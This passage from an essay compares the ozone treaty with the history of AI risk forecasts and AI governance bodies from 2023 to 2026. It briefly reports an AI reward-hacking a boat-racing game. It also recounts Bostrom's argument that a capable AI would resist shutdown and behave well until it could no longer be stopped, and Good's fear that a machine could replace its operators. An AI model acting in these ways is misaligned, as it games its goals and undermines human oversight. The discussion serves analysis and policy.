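Participants and historians disagree about what persuaded governments to accept the cuts of 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Antarctic hole played no part in the bargaining. Nobody yet knew its cause, so delegates worked from models of global ozone loss. Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, gives much of the credit to an international scientific assessment published in 1986. The assessment gave governments a common set of findings, including that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious ozone loss.

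The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole mattered even though delegates kept it out of the negotiations. The models' predictions had not become much more alarming since Vienna, yet governments that had refused any cuts in 1985 accepted a 50 per cent cut two years later. In her view, the hole made waiting for proof seem reckless.

The sequence of events partly supports both accounts. The aerosol bans, the convention and the commitment to negotiate a protocol all came before anyone outside a few research groups knew about the hole, so only the forecast can explain them. But the industry lobby didn't accept limits on growth until September 1986, more than a year after Farman's paper, and the United States proposed nearly eliminating CFCs that autumn. Companies also had a commercial reason to support a treaty, because they feared Congress would otherwise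 restrict only American firms.

The shock mattered more after 1987. In March 1988 an international panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere and that the evidence strongly implicated CFCs in the Antarctic hole. Within ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The London agreement followed in 1990. A complete phase-out was necessary because the original cuts were too small. The EPA had calculated that just stopping the concentration of CFCs from rising would take a cut of about 85 per cent.

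The forecast helped persuade governments to sign a treaty that would not have solved the problem, and evidence of actual damage persuaded them to strengthen it. Without the forecast, scientists in 1985 would have had an unexplained ozone hole and few measurements of the relevant reactions, and no negotiations would have been under way. It was also lucky that industry had based its products on chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. He thought that if industry had used bromine instead, a catastrophic hole would have appeared everywhere in the 1970s, before anyone could have explained it.

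By the rule of thumb given earlier, the treaty was late. The hole began to form around 1980, six years after the warning, but the protocol didn't come into force until January 1989, fifteen years after the warning. The treaty would have failed if the loss of ozone had been permanent, but sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer recovers as chlorine declines.

### Rules designed to be tightened

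Collingridge wanted decisions to be easy to correct, and the protocol applied that idea to its targets. Countries had to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. Many of the engineers worked for companies that used CFCs, so they could tell negotiators which substitutes worked in practice.

The parties could also speed up the cuts in a chemical the treaty already covered without asking every legislature to ratify the change. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each country had to ratify. A faster schedule needed only a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, and it would bind the countries that had voted against it. In practice the parties adopted these adjustments by consensus, but a reluctant government knew it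 could lose a vote. Governments in the talks on autonomous weapons face no such pressure, because any one of them can block a decision.

Trade rules discouraged governments from staying out of the treaty. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling to them, and later stop importing their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A country could not attract factories by staying out, because it would lose most of its export market. The economist Scott Barrett considers these rules central to the treaty's success. Once most large economies had joined, the others had more to lose by staying out than by complying.

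Poorer countries got ten extra years to meet the targets, but China and India still refused to join unless richer countries helped pay for the change. In London, governments created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund still operates, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029. The treaty's administrative office counts $360 million of this as new contributions and the rest as unspent money (Ozone Secretariat, 2026). The previous three-year total was almost $1 billion, the largest ever, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

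### The state of the recovery

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances covered by the treaty, the Ozone Secretariat reports. If current policies continue, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 international assessment, sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP, and are cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. An executive summary of the next assessment has been published and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US atmospheric agency NOAA.

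The size of the hole depends on the weather as well as on chlorine, so a single year is weak evidence of recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, after an unusually strong ring of winds kept a large area cold. NOAA (2026) reported that recovery was still on track, and quoted the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

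Newman had earlier led a simulation of a world in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. That world had lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The result is strong evidence that controlling CFCs mattered, but it exaggerates the effect of the treaty itself, because governments would surely have acted at some point as the losses grew.

Enforcement has mostly worked, with one serious breach. Scientists detected a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in foam, years after countries had reported the end of production. They found it by measuring the air rather than relying on national reports. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* summarises the evidence that about 60 per cent of the increase between 2012 and 2017 came from eastern China. Emissions fell after researchers exposed the rise. However, large areas still lack monitoring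 stations, and in November 2026 the parties to the treaty failed to agree on how to run new ones.

The treaty limits production and consumption but not leaks, and CFCs still escape from old refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* estimates that these leaks could delay the closing of the Antarctic hole by as much as six years.

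Another gap came from a mistaken forecast. Negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up to make other products, because they expected only 0.5 per cent to escape and production to decline. Instead, use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to a study reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimates that the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

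### Whether it was an easy case

Sceptics say the ozone treaty offers few lessons because the problem was unusually easy. There is a lot of truth in this. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other firms made most of the rest. CFCs made up only around 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and their makers were well placed to sell the replacements.

The United States also had a strong interest in acting. The EPA estimated that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. It found that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country did so.

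Despite those figures, officials in the Reagan administration fought over the treaty, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. Britain and France had major CFC producers and resisted deep cuts. The Soviet Union signed only after negotiators let it finish the CFC plants in its current five-year plan.

The claim about substitutes is even weaker. Spray cans had cheap alternatives to CFCs in 1974, but refrigerators and car air conditioners still had no commercial replacement in 1987. Chemists had identified candidates in the 1970s, and DuPont said in 1986 that it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The electronics industry, which used CFCs to clean circuit boards, found it could often change the soldering process and skip the cleaning. Many of the substitutes that made the treaty look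 easy were available because governments had decided to restrict CFCs.

Climate change lacked most of these advantages. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and their producers could not simply switch to selling a different chemical. Governments copied the ozone method, signing a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding cuts for rich countries in Kyoto in 1997. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable trade rules, and the United States never ratified it. The law professor Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties' estimated effects on Americans, citing benefits of $12 billion and costs of $325 billion for Kyoto. More recent estimates of the damage from warming are much higher, but American politicians in the 1990s saw large immediate costs for a benefit that would go mostly to other people.

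The ozone treaty has done better on one part of the climate problem. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The new rules affected many of the same companies and officials as the old ones, and the Multilateral Fund already existed to help poorer countries pay.

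## What was foreseen about AI, and how accurately

Writers began to warn about intelligent machines some eighty years before the first electronic computers, whereas the chemists who warned about the ozone layer were worried about gases that companies already sold. By the end of the 1970s, writers had published most of the main arguments about AI that people still use. They were much better at describing what might happen and how than at predicting when, and they rarely proposed anything a government could have adopted.

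### From Butler to Good

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. It treated machines as a form of life that people were helping to evolve. Butler expected machines to hold "the real supremacy over the world" eventually, but gave no date beyond "the course of ages". He proposed destroying every machine immediately. The letter was at least partly a joke, and the proposal had no chance of being adopted.

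Alan Turing mentioned Butler's later novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture. He said that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk that May, he predicted that by the end of the century computers' answers to questions would be indistinguishable from a person's, according to The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts* (2018). He was much vaguer about when the danger would come, saying it would almost certainly be within a thousand years if it came at all. He had no remedy, and said that people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept control by turning off the power.

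Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied control in machines and animals, gave the clearest early account of how automation could harm the people using it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine may pursue the purpose its owners gave it when they wanted something slightly different, and may work too fast for them to notice in time. In his example, a factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible and is bankrupted by a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener was more worried about a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points while destroying the country.

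Wiener's remedy was mostly to ask people to make sure they had given the machine the right purpose, and to improve their understanding of machines as fast as the machines improved. He refused to predict dates, even for chess. His friends correctly told him that a computer would play at master level in 10 to 25 years, and a program called Belle earned a master rating in 1983.

The mechanism has since appeared in real systems. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming this would teach it to finish the race. The program instead drove in circles hitting the same targets, and scored higher than human players without finishing.

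I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that it would happen in 1978. In 1965, he thought it more likely than not to happen before the end of the century.

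Good's remedies changed as well. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and thought an American and a Russian machine would probably agree to merge. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also called it the last invention people would need to make, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening and this condition.

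Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also warned that a power switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and later replace them with robots. The association was the most practical proposal of the period, since a few academics could have set it up cheaply. The first organisation devoted to the subject, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), opened thirty years later. By 1998 Good had changed his mind about building the machine early, and wrote in a biographical note that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper.

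Some of these men's ideas came from others. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists the first appearance of each argument up to 1993, and many come from fiction. In a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots built to protect people from harm take over every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In a 1977 novel, a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret.

### From Vinge to the open letters

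In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if machines surpassed human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that advances in automation give such a large commercial and military advantage that a country which banned them would only ensure that "someone else will get them first".

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the fullest account up to then of how people could lose control of a very capable machine. He argued that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. It might behave well until people could no longer stop it. He took his dates from surveys in which experts gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040. His main remedy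 was to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one.

The open letter that followed in January 2015 was much milder. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) referred to "avoiding potential pitfalls" and attracted more than 11,000 signatures. It gave no date, described no particular disaster, and proposed more research as the remedy. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from a Cambridge research centre, lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the first signatories.

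Two public warnings about AI in 2023 differed in what they asked for. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no date, mechanism or specific remedy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which did not commit their companies to a pause.

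### Whether an early name helped

John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop. If the transition began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people had a name for it 67 years in advance. British factories, by contrast, had been running for decades before anyone wrote of an industrial revolution. AI is unusual by that comparison, but less so among individual technologies. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs 31 years before the first one, and people imagined flying machines for centuries before one flew.

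The term "AI" covers such different technologies that it gives people little idea what to expect. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the situation to a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for everything from bicycles to spacecraft, so people who argue about vehicles are often talking about different things. In the 1980s "AI" usually meant programs that followed rules written by specialists. Thirty years later it mostly meant software that learned to recognise images and speech, and many people now use it to mean chatbots.

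Governments acted on forecasts about AI in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project, which cost about $400 million, to build computers for logical reasoning. Britain and the United States started their own programmes to avoid falling behind. The Japanese machines had little commercial success, and the methods behind today's models came mostly from elsewhere. The governments believed AI was coming but expected the wrong kind, and they responded by trying to build it first.

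Some early guesses about design were very accurate. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", as the leading models do. In 1962 he also thought that people would be able to program computers in ordinary language if, and only if, machine translation became nearly perfect. Language models have since made both possible. But he expected governments to build the machine, as did the writer Cade, who in 1966 predicted a major national effort. Anyone who planned for that would have drafted a treaty between superpowers and left out private companies.

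The sceptics are therefore mostly right about the name, but less so about the warnings as a whole. Wiener's argument applies to any fast machine with a badly specified purpose, whether it runs on programmed rules or a neural network. An engineer could have used it in 1960, but a legislator could not, because Wiener never identified which machines needed regulating or when. Naming the technology early also doesn't make its consequences foreseeable, even now. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that a technology can be "normal" in their sense without being mundane or predictable.

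### The record of recent forecasts

Forecasters now predict scores on particular tests by particular dates, so their accuracy is easier to check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and they did so only slightly.

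| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solving a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
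| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about progress than most other forecasters, so the typical forecast for FrontierMath was even further off. He had also put the chance of AI solving a major open maths problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that future progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10 per cent is to 20 per cent, not 12.

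Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme, has also done well, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

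*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives a different impression because it selects different forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions, and four had failed because they expected too much. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon replace radiologists and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are very few, and the site deliberately picks high-profile ones. This record is compatible with Todd's, since people who make headlines about AI are not typical forecasters, and it is easier for a model to pass a test than to do a whole job. Todd has publicly argued that very capable AI may arrive soon, which gives him a reason to notice forecasts that were too slow, although he counts his own among them.

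Forecasters still expect broader milestones to be distant. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

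Those dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and would reach 50 per cent only in the late 2050s.

One of the same survey's short-term forecasts was almost met before the survey closed. When it opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The panel may well have underestimated progress over the 24 years to 2050 too, though this result doesn't show that the 2050 date is wrong, because that milestone covers every desk job and depends on cost as well as ability.

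### Right about the event, wrong about the date

Turing and Good were right that machines would hold conversations and use neural networks, but they expected this too soon. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with the model GPT-4.5, and mistook the model for the person 73 per cent of the time. By that standard, Turing's prediction was about 25 years too early. By contrast, the maths result that the researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected in thirty years took less than two.

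Forecasts that are too early affect lead time differently from forecasts that are too late. Suppose a country needs twelve years to persuade its legislature, agree on a law and train inspectors. If it had believed Good in 1962, it would have expected to have sixteen years and could have been ready by 1974. The inspectors would have had nothing to inspect for decades, and a finance minister would surely have closed their office. Good's failed date would also have made the next warning harder to believe. If the country had planned around 2054, it would have seen no need to begin until 2042, sixteen years after the event.

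Preparing for the early part of a forecast range makes sense, at least where preparation is cheap, because a forecast that proves too late may leave no time to prepare, while one that proves too early wastes money and credibility. The panel's experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20 per cent overall. A twelve-year programme would have to begin by 2027 to finish by then, even though the headline date is 2050.

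Forecasts also change too much to serve as a timetable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows a group of forecasters who mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. A government that adjusted its plans each time would have reversed course twice within about three years, less time than most treaties take to negotiate.

### Companies founded out of concern about AI

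The Einstein–Szilard letter shows how people who fear a technology can end up calling for its development. People concerned about AI have founded AI companies as well as written letters. Even the Singularity Institute began in 2000 with the aim of building a superhuman AI, before its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that safety had to come first.

Concern about the risks of AI shaped DeepMind and helped it find money, but its founders would probably have wanted to build AI anyway. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. Hassabis has usually described the aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve other problems, especially in science. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference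 that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology.

The link is much more direct for OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Vinge had made a similar argument in 1993. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December, and said that a leading laboratory should put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

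In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. The company set out its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident it would go well. They argued that researchers need to work on the most capable models because some safety problems appear only in those, and that a laboratory needs commercial income to afford to build them. They also hoped to influence other companies and governments. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but did not release it until rivals had nearly caught up, which suggests that the founders took seriously the risk of speeding up a race.

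Yudkowsky wrote that the launch of OpenAI destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among people who worried about AI, and turned the question into who would build it. On this view, each founder's reasoning may be sound, but every new company adds a competitor, however careful it is. Other critics reject the warnings about powerful AI. After the March 2023 letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the software can do and distracts from harms that companies already cause, such as exploiting workers. If they are right, the warnings partly served to advertise the software.

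Altman has agreed with part of the first criticism, though he did not mean it as criticism. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai".

Much of the progress had causes other than warnings about extinction. In 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto used chips designed for video games to show how well large neural networks could recognise images. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models. But OpenAI spent heavily on enlarging language models when most laboratories did not, and the success of ChatGPT pushed Google and others to release products sooner. Safety research also contributed. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train a system on people's judgements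 of its behaviour, partly to avoid Wiener's problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough to sell. Paul Christiano, who led that work, has defended it, arguing that it had a fairly small effect on the pace of AI progress and made later safety research possible.

The warnings therefore probably made today's systems arrive sooner, perhaps by a few years, although nobody can measure this. Without them, a delay of decades seems unlikely, because chips were getting cheaper and Google already had the researchers and the money. The founders' defence depends on whether their companies made AI safer than the laboratories that would otherwise have led. That is hard to judge from the founders' original motives, since all three companies came to need large sums from investors or a parent company that expected a return.

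## The AI institutions built from 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people had been publishing warnings about intelligent machines for almost 160 years, and governments had built very little in response. The US National AI Initiative Act had become law in January 2021 (House Science Committee, 2026). It mainly required federal agencies to coordinate research, though it also led the government's standards agency to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. UNESCO had adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics. China had made companies register some of the algorithms that recommend posts and products. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and the European Union (EU) was still negotiating a general law on AI.

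Governments and companies did much more over the next four years. Their arrangements differ mainly in whether they let somebody gather information about AI models, set standards for developers, or stop a developer from doing something, and very few include the power to stop a developer. The table's final column is a matter of judgement, because the release of ChatGPT was an event that made older forecasts easier to believe.

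| Institution | Proposed | In force | Whom it binds | What it can compel | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | November 2023 | Nobody | Nothing | Forecast |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | 2024 | Nobody | Nothing | Forecast |
| International summits | 2023 | November 2023 | Nobody | Nothing | Forecast |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | September 2024 | August 2025 | Nobody | Nothing | Forecast |
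| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Firms and public bodies that supply or use the systems | Risk controls, records, human oversight, withdrawal from sale | Mostly harms already seen, such as biased software |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | May 2022 | August 2025 | Developers that offer models in the EU | Tests, incident reports, withdrawal from sale | Event (the spread of language models) and forecast |
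| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports | Forecast |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports | Forecast |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025, in earlier bills | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same, and yearly audits from 2028 | Forecast |
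| White House accord | September 2026 | September 2026 | Six companies, morally | Nothing | Event (AI agents that hacked other companies) |

### The British and American institutes

In April 2023 the British government gave a new taskforce £100 million to study the most capable AI models, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's staff test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that the first step was to understand what advanced models could do and what risks they posed, and that this knowledge would inform regulation.

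Ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They also gave it a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), a record of parliamentary business.

The institute has done the first step well. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruiting skilled staff on lower salaries than companies pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access is under threat.

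Britain has not introduced the binding rules that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised for the few companies developing the most powerful models. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, Peter Kyle had said before he became technology secretary in July 2024 that companies would have to share test data with the government and tell it before building systems above a certain capability. A year after Labour took office, a minister answered a parliamentary question about whether the institute would get statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* that the government's programme for the following session, announced in May 2026, contained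 no AI bill.

The United States began with more legal force: in October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The American AI Safety Institute survived, but became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

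The centre is small for its task. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

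In June 2026 Trump also signed an order inviting companies to give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the agencies cannot approve or block a release. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company was following it.

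### The summits and the UN panel

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also agreed to support an international scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks describing the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company sets its own levels and judges whether it has exceeded them.

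Governments then lost interest in safety as the main theme. The Paris summit in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the AI Impact Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance. The panel's 40 experts write a yearly summary of the evidence but may not recommend particular policies. The United States voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026.

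Governments were already negotiating a binding protocol when the 1986 scientific assessment of the ozone layer came out. The AI panel reports to governments that are not negotiating a comparable treaty, so they can accept all of its findings without having to make any decisions.

### How the EU regulated a technology that changed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit.

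A general-purpose model did not fit this scheme. The same model can write poems, rank job applicants and answer medical questions, so its developer could have argued that it had not built a high-risk system. A small firm that adapted the model for recruitment would have had to meet the duties for high-risk systems without knowing how the developer had trained it.

France, which was chairing the negotiations between national governments, proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022. The governments settled their position a week after ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament added stricter duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy nearly blocked the agreement because they wanted model developers to regulate themselves. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the Act came into force in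 August 2024.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

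operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can add models that fall below it.

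These rules give the Commission the strongest powers of any institution in the table. It can demand documents, test a model and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But it cannot stop a company from training the model in California or using it there, and it has held these enforcement powers only since August 2026.

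The rules on high-risk uses, the core of the original proposal, have fared worse. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to follow, and several countries were late in choosing authorities to enforce the rules. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

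The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Agreeing on the law took about half of that time, and preparing to enforce it will take the rest.

The same amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU thus acted faster against a harm with thousands of identifiable victims than against the risks it had spent years trying to anticipate.

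### What European experts expected in 2024

The delay fits the view of an expert panel, surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues, that enforcing rules would matter more than drafting them. The survey was a Policy Delphi, which uses several rounds of questions to map experts' disagreements without pushing them towards consensus. Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. They rated possible policies on five-point scales, including how likely and how desirable each was.

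The panel considered some of the policies it most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens in decisions about AI, less probable and less feasible. This is probably because citizens' panels take time and have no strong lobby behind them, while companies have an immediate reason to oppose new duties. A panel with more people from industry might also have wanted different policies.

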